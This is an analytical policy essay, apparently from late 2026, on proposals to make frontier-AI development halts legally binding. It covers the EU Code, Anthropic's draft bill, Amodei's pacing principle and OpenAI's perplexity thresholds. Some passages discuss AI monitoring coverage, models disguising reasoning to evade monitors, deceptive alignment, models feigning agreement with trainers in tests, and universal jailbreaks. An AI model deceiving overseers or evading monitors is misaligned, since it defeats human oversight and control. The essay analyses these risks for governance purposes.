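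Under the version of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model. The criteria normally include measurable tiers based on what models can do, and signatories must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, or if they can foresee that it soon will not be, then before proceeding they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risk again.

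This effectively requires developers to pause when safeguards fall short, and it covers development as well as release. It also applies before a model crosses the threshold, whereas the American laws let each developer decide whether to act that early. Its weakness is that developers write their own criteria, so a signatory with vague criteria could argue, as OpenAI did in California, that the requirement never applied.

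Other parts of the Code limit that freedom. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories should in many cases use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. A developer could therefore not easily defend an outdated classifier when better ones exist. The AI Office also receives frameworks and model reports that the public may see only in summary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice but would improve safety only if companies adopt it widely.

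The Code's security commitment has an exemption, similar to a marginal-risk clause, for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would generally gain little from stealing such a model, but a specialised model could be less capable overall and still be better at finding software flaws.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on its own judgement. It can demand documents, and if those are insufficient it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, the same as the cost of a 30-week halt at $50 million a week. Such a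 fine could exceed what the company would save by ignoring an order.

Before making a demand, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. For example, a developer could agree to keep a model off the European market until its classifiers had passed a stated test. If the Commission made that agreement binding, it could enforce the pause.

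The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market, which works better for missing misuse protections than for missing weight security or containment. The act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a developer could probably train and test a dangerous model in-house without facing such a restriction. A signatory's commitment not to proceed also covers development, but the Commission would find it harder to enforce against a model that Europeans cannot buy.

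### The White House accord

The main federal instrument in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. None of these three measures requires a company to stop work when safeguards fall short.

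State law could still give part of the accord legal effect. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor under the accord might be liable there. This depends on the state laws surviving, and according to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override them.

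## Proposals to make the halt binding

Under American law in late 2026, a frontier developer must stop work over a missing safeguard only if its own framework requires it. That autumn, Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI each proposed industry-wide rules. The proposals differ most in who could order a halt and how much proof the order would require.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

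On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

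The two figures match those in California's AI laws, but the draft used them to limit when the government could act, while SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must cover.

The word "imminent" narrows the power considerably. Suppose a company releases a model that is past its biological threshold, and testers can defeat the model's classifiers in an afternoon. A novice using the model may still need months to make a weapon, and nobody can say who that person is or when they will succeed. A court might find the danger serious but not imminent and leave the model on sale. The inadequate safeguard would matter only as evidence of the risk. The bar on release in California's vetoed SB 1047 did not require the harm to be imminent.

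Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, argued that Anthropic's draft made a model much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The condition on fees would not prevent this, because a developer could offer every firm the same flat fee and hire the most lenient. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would still have to go to court.

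The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including Illinois's yearly audit requirement. Safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because states would lose some of their powers and the one federal department allowed to act would have to meet a very demanding test. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

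Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The new wording would answer the complaint about state powers but leave the test for blocking a model unchanged, since that test is in a separate part of the draft.

Anthropic had asked for more in June, when it proposed that developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests (Anthropic, 2026). Civil penalties would be tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as this framework. The October draft is hard to reconcile with that position.

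### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five parts in the same essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) both summarise the parts:

- Developers would assess risk when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
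- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
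- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last of these, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would legally require a pause when safeguard requirements are unmet. He prefers it to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and he suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. His essay gives no values for the thresholds.

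His testing principle also lets regulators stop a model, but they must first conclude that its risk is unacceptable. Under the pacing principle, they would only have to find that the model had reached a level and that a required protection was missing, which is easier to establish and to defend in court.

The effect of the pacing principle depends heavily on its wording. In Mynavi's account, the authorities would be able to block the model, so a developer with a missing safeguard could apparently carry on until an official intervened. A bill could instead forbid the developer to proceed until the agency had confirmed that the safeguards were in place. A slow review would then delay the developer instead of leaving the public exposed.

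A law binding every American frontier company would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic cited in February as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would have much force. A company that treated a mandatory risk assessment as a formality could produce one that satisfied the law and revealed little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic already has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

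Amodei's essay also differs from the October draft in its treatment of state law. He wants a federal act to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, so a developer that knew its classifiers were failing could not defend itself by pointing out that no agency had ordered it to stop.

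### The waiting period before a model helps build its successor

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from the full version, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and considers the latter dangerous for any company to attempt. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

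The wait would give people time to study a model before it influenced the next one. It would also cap how fast the cycle could turn. If each model needs help from its predecessor, W is the wait in days and B is the time it takes to build a model, then:

generations per year = 365 / (W + B)

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
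| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait slows developers modestly while models take half a year to build, but would slow them greatly if that time fell to a week. This fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Developers could keep using older models during the wait, so it would slow them less than the table suggests.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast". He argued that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from its current rate, as Common Dreams reported. The formula limits the number of generations but not the size of each improvement, which supports his argument. If a model's ability doubled with each of three generations in a year, it would still increase eightfold that year.

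A developer could also avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps. If the rule covers only models that are "much more capable" than the last one, five successive improvements of 15% would double capability without triggering it. Drafters could close this gap by comparing each model with the most recent one that had served a waiting period. The exemption for safety work also needs a definition, since a training improvement that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

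A wait of fixed length ends on a set date even if the developer has found a serious problem, unless the agency extends it, so it is not a pause conditioned on safeguards. A bill could combine the two by letting the wait end only after the developer had completed specified tests of the new model.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. The model can do safety and security research during that time if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei conceded that two weeks is much less than he wants the law to require, and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

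### OpenAI's shared thresholds

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want the industry to adopt common standards with two elements. The first would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second, which takes the if-then form, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

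The limit on superintelligence would go further than an ordinary threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. On that view, good classifiers and secure weights would not be enough to justify building it. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

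OpenAI bases its case for common standards on the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. It halted training in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI wants the criteria at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a developer can observe what a model is doing. It chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The safeguard therefore tends to weaken as the need for it grows, which is a good reason to make it a condition of proceeding. Pachocki's essay of 22 November cited monitoring a model's internal reasoning as an example of the progress he had in mind.

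OpenAI proposed no passing score. A binding rule could start with the share of dangerous actions that the monitors catch:

share caught = share of activity monitored × share of dangerous actions detected in it

METR and Redwood Research estimated in July that OpenAI's monitoring coverage was 75% to 94%. At that coverage, monitors that detected 90% of the dangerous actions in the traffic they covered would catch 68% to 85% of all dangerous actions. Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting dangerous actions, but a model that disguises its reasoning might evade monitors that catch every planted example.

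The proposal also has no enforcer or timetable. Infocom, a Greek outlet relaying TechCrunch, noted that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal. Competitors that agree to hold back their products might also need government approval to avoid antitrust trouble.

### Why perplexity scores compare poorly

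OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. To calculate it, testers give a model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The score that OpenAI publishes is the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to this score, and it can be read as a number of equally likely choices. At its score of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 2.2 tokens. According to *OpenAI предложила общий показатель для измерения прогресса ИИ* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, or about two tokens. He offered that range as a forecast and did not propose it as a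 limit.

The score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so the sum in brackets is −1,000 for both. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,100, their scores are 0.77 and 0.91, and a limit of 0.8 would stop only the first company. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. OpenAI changed its method of splitting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for the change.

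The choice of test text matters just as much. A model that scores 0.5 on code and 1.1 on prose will average 0.8 on a test set that is half code and 0.95 on one that is a quarter code. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a limit gives companies a reason to look worse, and a developer close to the limit could add text that is hard to predict. An independent body would therefore have to hold a common test set and run it on every company's models. Outsiders cannot now verify even OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code.

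A common test set would still not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Toby Ord, who studies AI progress, suspected that the chart's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted to having little held-back text to test on.

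Perplexity still has advantages over computing power, the measure that current laws use. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation, and perplexity reflects those gains if they come in pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

### How the proposals differ

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place.

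| Proposal | Threshold | Required safeguard | Judge | Scope | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | None specified for blocking; the test is the risk | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | Release or use of a model | Court order against the model |
| Amodei's pacing principle | Capability levels, with no values yet | Safety and security standards matched to each level | Qualified agency, such as CAISSI | Training and deployment at frontier companies | Blocking order; liability for harm remains |
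| OpenAI's shared standards | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no values yet | Adequate safeguards, with monitorability first | Undecided | Frontier developers that agree | None proposed |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities | None would be enough | Congress, for ending the temporary pause | Advanced AI development | Legal ban |

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably struggle to stop the company with weak biological classifiers from the earlier example. An agency with the pacing power Amodei proposes could block the release as soon as it had set the threshold and confirmed the gap in safeguards. OpenAI's standards might not cover the case at first, because their first threshold concerns monitoring. The Sanders and Casar bill would have stopped development earlier, both at this company and at companies whose safeguards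 worked.

### Regulatory capture, China and the case for a ban

Some objectors expect the leading companies to shape any rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents shut out new competitors. He also complained that Amodei had no plan for keeping regulators in check, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the proposal. A start-up that buys or builds small models would be exempt, since Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies. The worry is more serious for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full set of duties just as it began to compete. To limit regulators' power, a bill could let an agency block a model at once but give the developer a quick appeal to a court.

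Bullock fears another kind of capture, in which Anthropic publicly asks for strong rules and lobbies for weak ones. He agreed with many of the November principles but noted that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. Amodei wrote that advocating for his five principles would be one of his top priorities. To test this, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic publicly state whether it supports the bill.

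The objection about China is that an American law would bind only American companies. Freedom Bunker reported that Chinese developers had released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei estimates a much larger gap, with American companies sometimes six to 12 months ahead. If he is right, a 90-day wait that set American companies back by its full length would use up between a quarter and a half of their lead. The setback would probably be much smaller, since other research would continue, but several waits in a year would add up. Amodei's answer is to pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. The objection is weaker against rules on weight security, because they also make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up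 by stealing American models.

Casar and Sanders think that slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a technical argument for this view. They wrote that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and that companies could then continue dangerous development with official approval.

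If they are right, the pacing principle fails at its first step, because an agency cannot match safeguards to dangers it cannot measure. A permanent ban on superintelligence has a similar problem, since somebody has to decide when a system surpasses human abilities. The bill's temporary pause avoids this problem by covering advanced development in general, but it would also stop work that may be safe.

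Amodei rejects a pause partly because of competition with authoritarian states, but also because he values AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asked him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. A yes would mean that his dispute with Casar and Sanders is mostly about whether China would agree, while a no would mean that they disagree about whether safeguards can ever be good enough.

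Congress may take up some of these ideas in 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Democrats would take control of both houses in January and that their leaders had joined calls for a bill. Republicans had done little to regulate AI, and President Trump had dismissed calls to do so. He could veto a bill, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a binding halt would probably need substantial Republican support while he is in office.

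## Whether such a pause is a compliance gap or a verdict on the technology

Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree partly about what a halt over missing safeguards means. It may be a finding about one company, which has not finished required work, or about the technology, because nobody knows how to make that kind of model safe. A rule can be worded the same way in both cases, but what ends the halt, and who can end it, will differ.

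### A defect with a known cure

On the compliance reading, a pause means only that the developer currently lacks protections the rule requires, and it ends once the developer has them. It implies nothing about whether companies should build powerful AI. METR's original account, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, fits this reading. It describes a responsible scaling policy, the 2023 name for a frontier safety framework, as setting out what a developer "is prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures", so the limit rises as the protections improve.

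Aviation regulators treat the grounding of a faulty aircraft type as a compliance gap. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the regulator had set new pilot training requirements. Other airliners kept flying throughout, and few people took the grounding as a judgement on air travel.

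The comparison assumes that investigators have found the fault, which they had not when the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, returned to service in 1954. After a Comet crashed that January, its British operator stopped flying the type and modified the aircraft to address the causes it thought likely. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up in the air. The British government then withdrew permission to fly. Investigators eventually traced the crashes to metal fatigue in the cabin, and the original version never carried airline passengers again. The operator had completed its planned repairs, but they did not fix the fault. After the second crash, nobody could specify the necessary repairs until investigators had found the cause.

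### Why supporters prefer the compliance reading

People who disagree about AI's overall danger can still agree on a halt of this kind. Karnofsky called if-then commitments a possible compromise between people who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who think it may never arrive. The first group gets protections in time, and the second accepts little more than the cost of testing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in his 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right* that companies and governments would more readily accept a conditional halt, which gives up possible future income, than an immediate pause, which gives up present income.

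Some supporters of scaling policies were much more pessimistic about AI than one must be to see a pause as a compliance gap. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be an immediate global pause on training, computer hardware and research methods. It might last decades, or be a series of pauses with small advances between them. He backed scaling policies because he thought a broad coalition would accept them, and he noted that people can agree on some conditions for a pause without thinking those are the only ones.

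The compliance reading also gives the developer a clear task. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition for resuming in mind, and should have it written into the rule. Supporters also pointed out that a later halt gives safety researchers more capable models to study, and that evidence of danger by then might persuade more people to keep the halt in place.

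Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on refining the idea, made a more cautious case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold, and that early policies like Anthropic's would help by creating urgency and making a pause more likely if protections came too slowly. He thought a durable, global and enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but he did not want it to be the only option.

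### Whether adequate safeguards exist

Treating such a pause as a compliance gap assumes that somebody can specify an adequate safeguard. Siméon Campos disputed this in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In ordinary risk management, he wrote, an operator has to show that the risk is below an acceptable level, and not knowing the risk counts as failure. US reactor designs, for example, must meet a limit of one expected core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Engineers can argue about that figure because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody has a comparable understanding of large language models.

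In its first policy, Anthropic judged it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could persist in the real world if it copied itself. Campos objected that this might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He had informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers ran as high as 5%. Such a poll is weak evidence about the risk. Experience since then is also weak evidence, because even a 5% yearly risk would leave about a 93% chance of no catastrophe in the roughly 18 months that Anthropic has run models under ASL-3 safeguards.

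Hubinger answered that developers can rely mostly on capability tests at first, because they need not prove that a model has good intentions if it is too weak to do much damage. Christiano thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's tests for ASL-3 would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he conceded that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". These are good replies for models below the threshold, but for a model above it, they depend on somebody inventing a safeguard in time.

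### Whether continued development becomes the default

Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it presumes, before anyone has run the test, that scaling will continue. He asked whether any result from Anthropic's biological risk research could make the company stop for two years. Critics had some reason to ask, since Amodei had said in an October 2023 interview that the "extreme position" of simply stopping did not make much sense to him. A commenter quoted the interview under Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. Another commenter calculated that a 1% chance of extinction from each tenfold increase in computing power would mean 80 million expected deaths, and wanted a moratorium until there were scaling policies that the world could widely accept.

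Hubinger replied that a scaling policy could also reverse the presumption. He thought a full stop was unrealistic in 2023, but that the best way to get one would still be a scaling policy with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". A government that believed no safeguard was adequate could enact such a policy. Christiano wrote that if protections did not improve, the question would be when to pause development, not whether to.

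For voluntary policies, later events support Campos. When Anthropic concluded that it might not be able to meet its higher requirements alone, it changed them and continued. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of responsible scaling policies. At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's essay had already disputed its title, arguing that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, though policies backed by international regulation might be.

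### Whether developers should write their own test

A developer that writes the requirement can choose one it expects to meet. Campos's main example was an exception in METR's general account that lets a careful company continue because others are reckless. He called it the "white knight clause" and asked which company would not see itself as the careful one. He wanted an independent group of forecasters and specialists in AI and risk management to estimate the yearly chance that particular states would steal an ASL-3 model, along with the chances of misuse and accidents, and to publish the method and results. Until then, he wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and say they were not recommending them as law.

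A reply under his essay accepted that existing policies were insufficient and said the disagreement was over whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier or harder. Christiano expected it to become easier, and wrote that he would otherwise have had significant reservations about the whole approach. Campos expected governments to enact the weak version, because companies would tell them that it required no trade-off between safety and progress.

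By late 2026, each had been partly right. Three American states had made frameworks of this kind a legal duty, as Christiano had hoped, but none of their laws included the missing requirement to halt. Karnofsky attributes this to lawmakers being much more willing to require what companies already do. Neither side can show that the alternative would have done better, since campaigners for an immediate pause had not won a law either.

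### Applying the promise backwards

Critics also argue that companies should act as if they had made an if-then commitment in 2020. Such a commitment would probably have promised a pause if models began to deceive people or to feign agreement with their trainers' aims, and models have since done both in tests, or come close. Companies should therefore stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have put them in place. On this view, it does not matter much whether a model has clearly reached the 2020 threshold, because a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

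The argument relies on people's tendency to adjust. Behaviour that would have caused alarm in 2020 becomes an ordinary finding in a safety report once products that show it are on sale and nothing terrible has happened. A threshold set before the product existed does not shift in this way.

Someone writing such a promise in 2020 would have known less than people do now. Anthropic, for example, decided a year after its first policy that self-replication should not automatically trigger ASL-3 protection. A promise from 2020 might similarly have stopped work over deception in an artificial test that a developer could contain. Stopping then would also have deprived researchers of the more capable models from which they have learned how such deception works. But a company that wants to continue is a poor judge of whether new knowledge justifies a looser threshold. A rule could require a public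 list of every superseded threshold and make the developer explain, for each new model, which of them it would have crossed and what evidence shows that they were wrong.

The retroactive halt also has no specified remedy. Researchers would first have to agree on what the safeguards are, and nobody can set a date for that.

### A test of curability

A pause is curable if there is a test the developer could pass and someone knows how to pass it. The pause then lasts roughly as long as the work takes. If either the test or the know-how is missing, its length depends on a discovery.

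Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the missing method, provided that one exists, and that there is a 30% chance that none does. If p is the yearly chance of discovery and n the chance that no method exists, the chance that the halt is still in force after t years is:

n + (1 − n) × (1 − p)^t

Dividing n by this figure gives the chance that no method exists, given that the halt has lasted so long.

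| Years since the halt began | Chance that it is still in force | Chance that no method exists, if it is still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | 71% | 42% |
| 10 | 54% | 55% |
| 20 | 39% | 78% |

The inputs are invented, but any similar inputs give the same pattern. Each year of failed research is some evidence that the requirement cannot be met. A halt that began because one company had not finished its work can therefore become a verdict on the technology, even if the rule stays the same.

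### Three gaps compared

| Missing safeguard | Is there an agreed test? | Who could supply the safeguard? | What the halt amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop amateurs from getting help with weapons | Partly, through hours of expert attack | The developer | A compliance gap |
| SL5 security | Only a draft standard | The developer, probably with a government's help | A moratorium until the government helps |
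| Assurance that a highly capable model is aligned | No | Nobody yet | A verdict, until somebody makes a discovery |

The classifier gap looked much harder to close two years ago. In September 2024 Karnofsky wrote that nobody could guarantee a way to make models refuse reliably within any particular time. Eight months later Anthropic judged that it had met its ASL-3 standard. Developers had put a separate filter around models instead of teaching them to refuse reliably.

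Whether developers can close this gap still depends on how strict the rule is. Karnofsky's original wording required that a determined person "would reliably fail" to get the advice. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, so on a strict reading no developer would have met the requirement. Resisting a state is harder still, so a drafter can turn a compliance gap into a verdict on the technology just by naming a stronger attacker.

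No developer meets SL5, so it is odd to describe its absence as one developer's failing. RAND thought developers would probably need a government's help to reach it, so a government that required SL5 without offering help would in effect be imposing a moratorium. A law that requires SL5 should therefore name the agency that has to help and set a date. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky judged the necessary measures incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed, so a company that adopted them to end a pause could develop AI much more slowly afterward.

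The alignment gap is different in kind. Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which measure whether it would try. He thought careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable, but nobody knew how to do safety evaluations robustly. He proposed testing whether developers understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. If no developer could pass, they would have to stop making models more capable and move their staff to studying those workings.

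This gives developers something to do, but it is open-ended research. Christiano wrote that the safety case Anthropic had planned for ASL-4 would need "novel science", and Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that even decades might not be enough for the necessary breakthroughs. By 2026 Karnofsky was still very uncertain about the size of the risk. He wrote that some dangers might appear only in highly advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand, and that developers might end up with only an educated guess. He also saw a real chance that AI itself would speed up the research enough to settle the matter.

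Astra's results illustrate why observed behaviour cannot yet substitute for such a test. Its record was clean in OpenAI's honeypot tests but not in the UK institute's simulation. A developer can still argue that a weaker model could do little harm even if misaligned, or that monitors would catch it. Those arguments weaken as models become more capable, and at some level of capability the developer would need the assurance that nobody can give.

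A halt at that level is a verdict that no one yet knows how to build adequate safeguards, and a discovery could overturn it. It is milder than the proposed ban on superintelligence or the limit OpenAI's leaders want, since neither specifies a safeguard that would be enough.

### Should the rule say which kind of halt it is?

A halt over a compliance gap should apply only to the company that has the gap. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Airbus could go on selling aircraft, and the prospect of losing sales to a prepared rival is part of what makes a company prepare. If no company can supply the safeguard, halting one leaves the same danger at all the others, so the halt has to cover every developer at that level of ability. The two kinds of halt also need different judges. An inspector can confirm that a system passed a named test, but a legislature, or governments acting together, should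 decide whether a new kind of argument about alignment is good enough to build on.

Stating in advance whether a pause would reflect a compliance gap or a verdict on the technology would also be more honest with the people who have to apply the rule. When a requirement looks like a list of tasks but nobody can complete it in time, staff come under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

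But nobody can reliably tell which gaps are curable, and a drafter in 2024 might well have misclassified jailbreaks. Labelling a gap incurable also gives a company less reason to spend money on it, and lawmakers who would accept a conditional halt might vote against one presented as a judgement on AI. A commenter on Hubinger's essay warned that demanding exact conditions for resuming before the science is ready may push researchers towards whatever they can measure, whether or not it has much to do with safety.

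Hubinger suggested putting an explicit placeholder in the policy for an alignment test that later research would supply. Anthropic did something close to this with ASL-4, then dropped the level before filling in the placeholder. A placeholder offers no protection if the company can delete it, but one written into a statute would remain until the legislature changed the law.

A rule can set consequences based on the facts about each safeguard, without labelling the pause a compliance gap or a verdict on the technology. For each safeguard, it can record whether a test exists, whether any developer has passed it, who has to supply what is missing and how long that should take. Suppose the entry for a classifier gap gives three months. A developer that passes the test after ten weeks resumes work without further permission. If no developer at that level has passed after six months, the halt extends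 to all of them, and only the legislature can end it without a passing result. If no test exists, as is the case today for alignment, the halt would cover all developers at that level from the start, with the same conditions for ending it.
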